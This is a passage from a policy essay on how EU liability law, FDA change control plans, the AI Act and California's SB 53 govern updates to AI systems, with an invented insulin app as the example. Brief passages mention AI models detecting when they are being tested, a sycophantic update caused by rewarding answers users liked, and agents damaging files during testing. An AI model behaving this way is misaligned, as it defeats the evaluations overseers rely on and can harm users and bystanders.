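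The chatbot's developer would argue that its answer is like the text of a newspaper. The woman's lawyer would reply that a person wrote the newspaper's words, while the chatbot's software produced the answer as it ran, and recital 13 recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". The lawyer has the better argument if she can describe a fault in the system, such as safeguards that weaken in long conversations, but a much weaker one if all she has is one false sentence. The Florida judge drew a similar line in *Garcia*, and the Court of Justice will probably have to decide where it falls. It should favour patients who use the insulin app, because a dose is the result of a calculation that the maker sells as a function.

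### A harm that only one user's copy could cause

The patient whose app learned from her flu has a copy that behaves differently from everyone else's. Recital 30 lets a court find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. This won't help her if she claims that the defect is her copy's estimate, since other patients' copies calculated theirs correctly. She has a stronger case if she identifies the defect as the learning rule, which every copy shares, because another patient's overdose after an illness would then support her claim.

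The maker might blame her data. Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce compensation because of the injured person's own fault, but catching flu and wearing a sensor are not faults. Entering meals she never ate to get larger doses could be a fault, though recital 31 counts some misuse as foreseeable use, especially by groups such as children. If a family member entered the false meals, article 13(1) would prevent a reduction on that ground alone, unless the patient was legally responsible for that person.

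### A model launched before 9 December 2026

Article 21 keeps the 1985 directive in force for products placed on the market before 9 December 2026. Many AI products in use today will stay under the old law for a time, even if their makers update them after that date. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, came out on 17 November.

An update can bring an older product under the new law if it is a substantial modification. The directive takes the threshold from product safety law, which for AI includes the AI Act. Where safety law sets no threshold, article 4(18) requires that the update change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and that it create a new, different or greater hazard. Recital 39 treats a product changed in this way and supplied again as a new product. Under recital 40, the new product dates from when the modification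 is actually made, even if the modification results from continuous learning. An app launched in 2025 that receives a small correction in January 2027 stays under the old law. If the January update instead lets the app control an insulin pump without asking the patient, and the maker had never assessed that, the app almost certainly comes under the new law.

No court has decided whether replacing the model behind a chatbot creates a new product or updates an existing service. The developer can call the change an update to a service it launched years ago, while an injured user will call the model a new product with a new name and its own safety report. The user's description seems closer to recital 13, which treats AI systems as products in their own right. It is also unclear which date counts for software, because EU product safety law ordinarily applies the date of placing on the market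 to each individual item, not to a whole product line. If courts do the same for software, a patient who downloads the app in January 2027 can rely on the new law, while her neighbour, who downloaded it in 2025 and now runs the identical version, has to rely on the old one.

### The ten-year limit

Under Article 17, the manufacturer's liability ends ten years after it placed the product on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, unless the injured person has already started proceedings. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but under recital 58 other updates do not. The injured person also has to sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue.

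This can produce odd results for software. Suppose a patient downloads the app in January 2027. In February 2037 the maker sends her a routine monthly update with a serious fault, which causes an overdose in March. Her right to compensation under the directive had expired in January, before the faulty code existed. If the same update had been substantial, she would have had until 2047.

Izquierdo Grau thinks the ten-year limit is unsuitable for products that keep learning. He notes that the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, had proposed relaxing it for damage caused by machine learning, but the legislators didn't adopt the proposal. But he also suggests that ten years may be enough because technology becomes obsolete so quickly, and that a fixed end helps companies buy insurance. These arguments are reasonable for a smart fridge, but less so for an app whose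 maker replaces every part of it while the patient keeps the same account for decades.

The limit also gives makers an awkward incentive to list many future changes at launch. A change foreseen in the maker's initial risk assessment isn't substantial under article 4(18)(b), so listing it can prevent the liability period from restarting. Gradual learning may have the same effect, because no single step is large enough to count as substantial. A court could address gradual learning by comparing the product with its original state instead of its most recent one, but this wouldn't address changes the maker had listed.

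### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, updated August 2026) listed three that had done so (Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania) and eight with published bills. It also found that national rules were beginning to differ, for instance on compensation for non-material harm such as pain and suffering.

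Germany was among the eight. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a vote in the German parliament for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirms that parliament passed the law that week. The law will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is late; its government consulted on a draft until 12 November but had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

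The delay could hurt an Austrian patient. A directive binds states, so she can't directly enforce it against a private company. Austrian courts would have to interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. If that failed, she might have to claim compensation from Austria for missing the deadline.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. That presumption would have addressed the difficulty of proving that a skipped test made a difference. The proposal would also have covered some harms that cannot by themselves support a claim under the product liability directive, such as discrimination and purely financial loss,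 where national law allows a claim for them.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, and in October 2026 members of the European Parliament pressed it to reconsider. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that in a debate on 22 October, Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the proposal but national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He said the AI Act and the new product liability rules cover some of the same issues. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, had argued earlier that month that fines under the act punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation.

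*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the AI liability rules "a big mistake", while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger, whose manufacturer is liable if it explodes.

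Her comparison is weaker than it sounds, because from 9 December an AI company whose product injures someone will be liable in much the same way as the maker of the charger. Her case for a law that covers the testing and development of AI is stronger. Recent incidents with AI agents have made this a current issue, as *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) noted in introducing an interview with Benifei. Under article 11(1)(a) of the product liability directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. If an agent damages a stranger's files during a test before launch, the stranger may therefore have to prove that the developer was careless, without the help that the withdrawn proposal might have given.

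## Approved plans for change in medical devices

The EU's product liability rules apply after an injury. Medical device regulators act earlier, because a company needs their permission before selling a device and may need it again before changing it. In the United States, the FDA can approve some changes in advance by authorising a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device. The maker can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new application. The FDA's recommendations for these plans are some of the most detailed official advice on testing updates to an AI system.

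### The older rule on changes

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker compares the device with one already on sale, called the predicate. Under FDA regulations, the maker needs a new 510(k) before making a major change to the device's intended use or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, and their makers must generally seek further approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if not significantly.

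The maker first decides for itself whether a change is significant. If not, it records its reasons in its own files and goes ahead. FDA guidance from 2017 gives examples of software changes that normally need no application, such as one that only strengthens cybersecurity. Retraining is harder to exempt because it is usually meant to change what the device tells a doctor or patient.

This rule gave makers a strong reason to lock their models. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. If every monthly version of the insulin app needed its own application, the maker would have two or three newer versions ready before it could release the first. A continuously learning model fits the rule even less well because it has no finished version to submit. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) describes a similar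 effect in the EU, where the cost of a new assessment often leads makers to sell fixed models. A fixed model is easier to regulate, but it can still suffer from drift, as happened with the sepsis model at the University of Michigan.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

In April 2019 the FDA proposed a different approach in a discussion paper. A maker would submit two documents with its device: "pre-specifications" describing the changes it expected to make, and an "algorithm change protocol" describing how it would control them. *FDA Proposes Regulatory Framework for AI- and Machine Learning-Driven SaMD* (Mulero, 2019) reported that the FDA might do only a "focused review" of some changes outside these documents. The agency acknowledged that it might need new powers from Congress to implement the approach fully, according to *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial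 Intelligence Software* (Covington, 2019).

In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for future changes. Congress did not give the FDA express authority to approve such plans until December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers medical devices of all kinds, whether or not they use AI.

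The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* lets a maker change a device without a new application if the change is consistent with the device's authorised plan. But the device must be safe and effective "without any change", so a maker can't get an unfinished device authorised by promising that later updates will make it safe. If a competitor uses the device as a predicate, it must compare its own product with the version the FDA originally authorised. Otherwise the competitor could rely on an updated version that the FDA had never examined.

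The FDA published draft guidance on change plans for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. It replaced the final version in August 2025 with a new one under the same title (2025). According to Brown and Szewczyk's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the new version keeps the three-part plan and the six example devices. The guidance isn't binding, and a maker can propose another kind of plan, but the maker has to follow a plan once the FDA authorises it.

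### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change the maker intends to make. The FDA recommends that this list contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so a promise to "improve the model over time" would be too vague.

The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It includes the acceptance criteria, the results a new version must achieve before release. The maker sets these in advance, so it can't lower them after a disappointing result.

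The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. The cumulative effect matters because changes that look safe separately can be harmful together, as in OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025.

A plan for the insulin app might include these three changes. The acceptance criteria are invented.

| Planned change | How patients receive it | Test | Acceptance criterion |
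|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining on pooled data | Everyone gets the same version after staff approve it | Stored glucose records that the developers have never seen | No increase in harmful doses for any listed group, including young children |
| Adapting the estimate of a patient's response to insulin | Automatically, and differently for each patient | Simulated patients who fall ill and recover | The estimate never moves more than 20 per cent from the doctor's figure |
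| Support for new glucose sensors | Everyone gets the same version after staff approve it | Paired readings from the new sensor and an approved one | The average difference is below 5 per cent |

### What the protocol covers

The FDA divides the modification protocol into four components, starting with data management. The maker explains how it will collect new data and whether the data represent the patients who will use the device, for example by age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease. The maker also keeps the test data away from the model's developers, and these data should generally come from different hospitals or clinics than the training data.

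The FDA also asks what will prevent developers from learning too much about the test data from repeated use. This is a danger for a maker that updates often. Suppose a version that is no better than the old one has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of improvement by luck. If the maker tries 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. New test data would expose most of these lucky passes, but collecting them for every update costs money.

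In the retraining component, the maker states which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or evidence of drift. The maker also explains how it will limit overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't hold for new patients.

The performance evaluation component contains the measurements, the statistical methods and the acceptance criteria. The maker tests the features it meant to change and any others the change might affect. It compares each new version with both the previous version and the original, which prevents small losses from accumulating unnoticed. Suppose a device detects 90 per cent of dangerous events, and an update passes if detection falls by no more than 2 percentage points. If each update lowers detection by 1 point and the maker compares it only with the previous version,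 ten updates can pass while detection falls to 80 per cent. If the results had no random variation, a comparison with the original would stop the third update.

If a version fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment. A maker could abuse this exception by attributing every failure to an outside cause, so its records of failed tests deserve as much attention as those of successful ones.

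The last component, update procedures, covers how the maker delivers the new version to devices, protects it from attackers and monitors it after release, and what the maker tells users. The FDA asks whether the maker has criteria for restoring an earlier version, though as a question to consider, not a requirement. It also asks whether the maker will rerun old patient data through the new version and tell patients if the result is meaningfully different. Rerunning old data would have little value for insulin doses already injected, but for software that looks for cancer, it could reveal a tumour the earlier version missed.

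### Changes that do not fit a plan

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use and, generally, within its indications, meaning the conditions and patients for which the FDA authorised it. The FDA illustrates these limits with hypothetical devices.

In one example, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the software still detects nearly as many emergencies. If the retrained model meets those criteria, the maker can release it without an application. If the maker then notices that the model can also predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

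Another example is software that helps clinicians assess skin lesions from photographs. Its plan allows the software to run on more smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification. It doesn't allow heat-sensing cameras or a version for patients to use on their own. A patient version would leave the model unchanged but introduce risks the maker had not assessed, such as patients misunderstanding the result.

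A change can also fall outside the plan because of how the maker carries it out. In a third example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan permits, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The FDA would then require a new application. A maker that releases the change without one could be selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, and the FDA could seize the device or seek a court order.

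Under these rules, the maker of the insulin app couldn't use its plan to let the app run an insulin pump without asking the patient. The plan could allow a new version of the supplier's language model, which counts carbohydrates, if the maker tests it first, but the maker can't follow any protocol if the supplier replaces the model without notice. The maker would need a contract that guarantees access to a fixed version until it has finished testing the next one.

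### Automatic changes and changes for one patient

The FDA accepts in principle that software may make planned changes without a person approving each one, and calls this "continuous learning". It will consider such plans case by case, taking into account the device's risks and the agency's own experience, and suggests that makers set boundaries on what the software can change by itself. The 20 per cent limit in the insulin app would be such a boundary.

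A plan may also let devices change differently in different hospitals or for different patients. The maker must explain which local conditions justify a difference, and the labelling should include information about the version each user has. These devices are harder to test because the maker can't examine every version before it reaches a patient. It can only test the method of adaptation, using cases such as a patient recovering from flu, and then monitor the results.

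Whether any authorised device already learns continuously depends on the definition. Healthcare Dive reported after the December 2024 guidance that AI devices on the market were locked. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) states only that most use fixed algorithms. But in May 2023 the FDA cleared the iLet Bionic Pancreas, which doses insulin automatically. Its software starts with the patient's weight and adapts to that patient's needs, without a release decision for each adjustment.

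The iLet adjusts dosing within a program whose method of adaptation stays fixed, unlike a neural network that rewrites its own weights. The insulin app estimates one patient's response in much the same way, so its maker could argue that personal adaptation is part of the device as originally authorised and not a later change. The FDA would still have to examine the method of adaptation before the app went on sale.

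### The update to Fibresolve

One example of a planned change is an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the device and its plan through the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with no predicate. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the update met the plan's conditions.

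The plan let the maker retrain the model and release a new locked version. The maker had to keep each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, so that the model could not score well by recognising patients whose data had been used to develop it. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software identifies) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the software rules out). Before release, the maker also compared the new version's results for subgroups of patients with the previous version's, to confirm that the new one was not meaningfully worse.

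The targets and the subgroup comparison detect different faults. In an invented example, the target for sensitivity is 70 per cent, the old version achieved 82 per cent and the new one achieves 75 per cent. The new version meets the overall target but is clearly worse, which only a comparison with the old version would reveal. The maker of the insulin app would need a subgroup comparison for the same reason.

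Under the Fibresolve plan, the model stays fixed between updates, so the maker can examine each new version as a finished product. The plan therefore doesn't show that a model that learns continuously can pass this kind of test.

### How many devices have plans

By September 2026 the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries, of which 96.2 per cent had come through the 510(k) route, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026). Few of these devices have an approved plan for change. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found that 28 of them (16.7 per cent) had one. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology.

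Researchers led by Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis also found that most makers of AI devices do not use plans, which they called a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). They may be right, but a count of plans can't prove it, because some makers may not intend to retrain their models and others may make only changes too small to need an application. The count also doesn't show how many makers with plans have used them. A published record of each update made under a plan, with its test results, would show this.

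### Whether to plan for changes or monitor risks

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019), Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen described the "update problem". A regulator that authorises a system able to learn can allow only the version it tested, or let the system go on learning. They argued against freezing the system, because patients would lose the benefit of improvements and the world around it would change anyway. But they also opposed making the company seek approval for every change, because this would be burdensome and would focus the regulator on whether the software had changed instead of whether patients faced more risk.

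The four scholars had in mind risks such as a shift in the kinds of patients who use a system, a change in the relationship between symptoms and disease, and instability, where a system treats two very similar patients differently. The first two can harm patients even if nobody alters the software. They concluded that regulators should focus less on plans for future changes and more on continuously monitoring risk.

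The criticism of the older rule is persuasive, and it applies to PCCPs too. A plan controls the maker's own changes, but not outside changes such as a new glucose sensor that reads slightly high. The FDA partly addresses this by asking for monitoring in the plan's update procedures, but a maker without a plan doesn't have to write those procedures.

Monitoring alone finds a fault only after patients have encountered it, a drawback that the scholars' argument makes easy to overlook. This matters more when faults take longer to detect. The insulin app receives a glucose reading within hours of each dose, so its maker could detect a bad update within days. Software that misses early tumours might go on missing them for years before anyone noticed. Makers of that kind of device have to rely mainly on testing before release to find faults.

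Other critics accept plans but find them too narrow or too vague. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that a plan covers only changes the maker can anticipate when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate them. This is true, but the FDA set that limit deliberately. The agency can't judge a change that nobody can yet describe, and a maker that thinks of another change later can still apply for permission. If the FDA approved a plan broad enough to include unforeseen changes, it would be trusting the company instead of assessing the product.

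The complaint about vagueness is stronger. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticises the guidance for not specifying how makers should measure safety over time, and proposes three measures, borrowed partly from finance. The first tracks whether a model's predicted risks still match patients' outcomes. The second limits the worst outcomes as well as the average. The third, cumulative regret, adds up the harm from following the system instead of the best available alternative.

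A limit on the worst outcomes would suit the insulin app. If an update makes 99 per cent of doses slightly better and 1 per cent much worse, the average may improve while more patients have seizures. Someone still has to decide how many seizures are too many, because a formula from finance can't supply that number. Each maker proposes a figure and the FDA reviews it. This allows for differences between devices but makes it hard for outsiders to know what the agency considers safe enough.

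### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

These difficulties increase with generative AI, which can answer the same question in different ways. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* stated in April 2026 that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI devices. However, IntuitionLabs' *Predetermined Change Control Plan* reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, software that uses a language model to communicate with patients.

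On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and the FDA left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) contains 26 questions and a way of ranking risk on two scales. The first measures how independently the software acts, from giving general information to acting with no supervision. The second measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. The insulin app directs an action but leaves the patient to inject the dose, so it falls in the middle of the first scale. It is near the top of the second because an overdose can kill.

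The FDA is considering a "competency assessment" for evaluating devices before sale, modelled on how doctors train and qualify. The maker would first run benchmarks, which are reusable tests of the device's clinical knowledge, reasoning and safety. It would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. It might run the device on past patients' records, or on current cases without showing the answers to the treating doctors. It could also have people act as patients, ask clinicians to judge the answers or carry out a full clinical study.

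The comparison with doctors is useful because it includes supervised practice and regular reassessment as well as an examination. It is less useful for interpreting a good result. A doctor who passes a difficult examination can almost certainly handle easier cases, but a language model can answer a hard question correctly and fail a simple one. A model may also have seen a public benchmark during training, or may detect when it is being tested. The confirmation stage should therefore carry more weight than the benchmark scores.

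After release, the maker might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of answers and watch for declining performance. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the maker may have to monitor not only its own model but also the foundation model, a general model, often from another company, on which it builds its product. In the insulin app, the foundation model is the language model that estimates carbohydrates. An update from its supplier might improve the model's conversation but make it worse at judging portions of pasta, and the app's maker would need to find out before patients injected the wrong dose.

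The paper also raises the question of master files for foundation models. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information that a device maker's application can refer to. The FDA could then see how a supplier tests its model without the device maker learning the supplier's trade secrets. A master file would protect patients only if the supplier also reported changes to the model in time for someone to test them.

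Commentators disagree about what is missing. Lenz, an expert on device regulation, thinks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and that the new names may cause confusion. She argues that the FDA should first explain how makers can define what a generative device is supposed to do, since acceptance criteria depend on that definition. She also doubts that the FDA will readily accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, because it has been reluctant to do so for other devices.

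*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) focuses on language models used as judges to grade other models' answers. If a maker uses a judge's scores to train a device or choose its next version, the judge's mistakes can carry over to the device. OpenAI had a similar problem when it rewarded ChatGPT for answers that users liked. In the discussion paper, the FDA suggests that AI judges should be independent, as human judges should, but doesn't specify what evidence would support a change chosen using a judge's scores. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that the maker carry out an independent clinical evaluation of any such change under its PCCP.

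That is a sensible precaution for a dose calculator, but it would make frequent updates expensive. The paper acknowledges that the feasibility and benefits of its proposals need testing. The cost would be easier to justify if makers reserved the full evaluation for changes that could affect treatment and used cheaper checks for other changes, such as rewording a greeting.

### Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom

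Japan has had a comparable system, known as IDATEN, since September 2020. A maker asks the authorities to confirm a plan for later changes and then notifies them before making each change. An American maker with a PCCP usually only documents the change internally, so the Japanese authorities can better track how often makers use their plans.

Canada adopted an approach very close to the American one. Under Health Canada's 2025 guidance, a maker can include a PCCP in its licence application and later make the planned changes without applying to amend the licence. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.

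The United Kingdom agreed on guiding principles for PCCPs with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the principles require makers to define planned changes clearly and be able to verify them. In 2024 the British regulator, the MHRA, said it intended to introduce PCCPs. The European Commission has proposed adding them to the EU's medical device rules, and the AI Act already contains a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance.

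## When a change requires a new assessment

The AI Act's exception for planned changes applies well beyond medicine. The 2024 EU act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are part of products that already need an outside safety check, such as medical devices and lifts. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in the act, such as selecting job applicants, marking exams or policing. Before launch, the provider (the company that markets the system under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the act's requirements, including those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification.

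### What counts as a substantial modification

The European Commission's text of *Article 3* sets two conditions. The first is that the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first assessment. The second is that the change either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. If another company makes such a change, it becomes the provider of the modified system and has to assess it. The EU's product liability law uses the same threshold, so one update can both require a new assessment and restart the ten-year liability period.

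*Recital 128* of the EU AI Act is broader than the article because it includes any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The article prevails, so a provider that changes the operating system and finds that compliance is unaffected shouldn't need a new assessment, though it will have to run many of the same tests as an assessment to find that out.

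*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies the definition to a hiring tool. A retailer buys software that ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them.

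Smaller changes are harder to classify. The department might retrain the tool on the past year's applications, which could change how its results differ between demographic groups. The vendor might replace the language model the tool uses. Or the department might lower the score needed for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provides. This changes who gets interviews without changing the code or the training data.

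The work required for a new assessment varies greatly. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system. The insulin app would need an assessment by an outside body, because EU law requires one for medical devices of its kind. CERRE points out that general EU guidance on product rules also lets a maker reuse earlier tests for anything the change did not affect. A provider would therefore be exaggerating somewhat to say that every substantial modification means starting again.

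### Changes that a learning system makes by itself

The European Commission's text of *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after launch. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The insulin app's weekly adjustment to each patient fits that description. Its monthly version, which staff test and release, fits less well, but the maker can still plan for it, because Article 3's definition of substantial modification excludes planned changes for every kind of system.

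The exception resembles an American PCCP, but with less detail about what a plan should contain. Like the ten-year liability limit, it gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice, since it determines who will have to reassess the system later. The wording limits this strategy because a provider has to determine in advance changes in *performance* as well as changes in the software. A vague promise of improvement therefore shouldn't be enough, just as it isn't in a PCCP. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes require a new assessment.

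A limit on learning is useful only if the software enforces it. Suppose the maker of the insulin app documents that its estimate will stay within 20 per cent of the doctor's figure, but doesn't build that limit into the software. A patient then catches flu and the estimate falls by 40 per cent. On a literal reading of the law, the app on her phone may have undergone a substantial modification that nobody decided on, and would need a new assessment by the maker. A regulator would more sensibly treat the episode as a failure to meet the accuracy requirements.

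### Feedback loops and monitoring

A learning system can also pick up bias from its own output. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

The insulin app could easily produce such a loop. After the patient's flu, its estimate of how far one unit lowers her reading is still 30 instead of 50, so at a reading of 250 it advises 4.3 units, which would take her to 35. She feels faint and eats glucose tablets, which raise her reading by 100, so she ends at 135. If she doesn't record the tablets, the app registers a fall of 115 from 4.3 units, or about 27 per unit. It then lowers its estimate and advises a larger dose next time. The maker could break the loop by having the app ignore readings that follow a dangerous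 low, or ask the patient whether she ate anything.

Article 72 also requires the provider to monitor the system throughout its life by collecting and analysing performance data and checking that the system still complies with the requirements. A recital in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, a law firm's edition of the act, describes monitoring as key to dealing with the risks of systems that keep learning. Monitoring is also the only way a provider can discover that such a system has gone beyond its documented plan.

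Trying an update on a few real users is more complicated. The act exempts testing before launch, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that sending a modified high-risk system to 1 per cent of a provider's users could count as research on a new version or as deployment of a modified system. Deployment would require any new assessment to come first. The act has a separate route for real-world tests, which requires a written plan, registration and the participants' informed consent. The safest course is to finish the assessment and then release the update in stages, though the provider then can't use the trial's results in the assessment.

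### The postponed dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as the insulin app. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the act takes full effect. Articles 43 and 72 were not postponed, but they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed.

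The amendment left the definition of substantial modification and the exception for learning unchanged. But it replaced a planned compulsory monitoring template with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish with guidance by 2 September 2027.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its "type and model" went on sale before the rules started to apply. Two patients who download the same insulin app in different years would therefore be in the same position, which may not be true under the product liability directive.

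The exemption's duration is less clear for an app with monthly updates. According to the amending regulation's recitals, the exemption lasts while a system's design "remains unchanged", but they also state that a "significant change" ends it. The original act's recitals equate a significant change with a substantial modification. That doesn't fully solve the problem, because an older system never had a first assessment under the act, so there is no plan against which to judge a later change. A maker that launches before August 2028 has a reason to avoid ambitious improvements afterwards, much as American device makers had reason to lock their models before PCCPs were available.

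The amendment is more helpful about suppliers. The act already required the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The amendment names AI models among those components and allows fines for breaches. It doesn't expressly require a supplier to announce a new version, so the insulin app's maker would still need a contract term requiring this.

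### General-purpose models

These rules depend on comparing a changed system with one assessed for a particular purpose. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has no such purpose, and the act regulates it separately. Its provider must keep up-to-date documentation of the model. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to public safety or society. The act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

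Under the guidelines on these duties that the Commission published in July 2025, a model's life begins with its large initial training run and includes everything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after launch. If a company develops five versions from one initial run and gives each a new name, they count as one model. The provider's duties continue throughout the model's life, so a provider gains nothing by arguing that an update is too small to count as a new model.

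The guidelines use a different test for another company that modifies the model, which becomes a provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The new provider's duties are limited to the modification, such as documenting the new training data, unless the model poses systemic risk, in which case they are much heavier.

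Meta's Llama-3.3-70B shows how high the threshold is. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Since each token takes roughly the same amount of computing in further training as in the original training, another company would have to train the model on about 5 trillion more tokens to cross the threshold. A fine-tune on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each uses 3 million tokens, one five-millionth of the original training. The Commission expected few modifications to qualify at first.

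The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) describes more precisely what providers of models with systemic risk should do when a model changes. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined that explanation. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, a serious incident and a material change in the model's capabilities or "propensities" (its behavioral tendencies). If the signatory plans to release a deliberate change of this kind, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before the release.

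The company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions like those in OpenAI's framework. Because the code mentions propensities, it can cover changes that make a model refuse fewer requests, which company policies that look mainly for new capabilities can miss.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Developers must publish a report with each new or "substantially modified" model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

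The statute doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to follow the framework. This lets a company choose a definition that suits it, but the company must publish that definition before anyone knows which update will cause trouble. Smaller developers of frontier models must also publish the basic report, but don't have to disclose how they decide.

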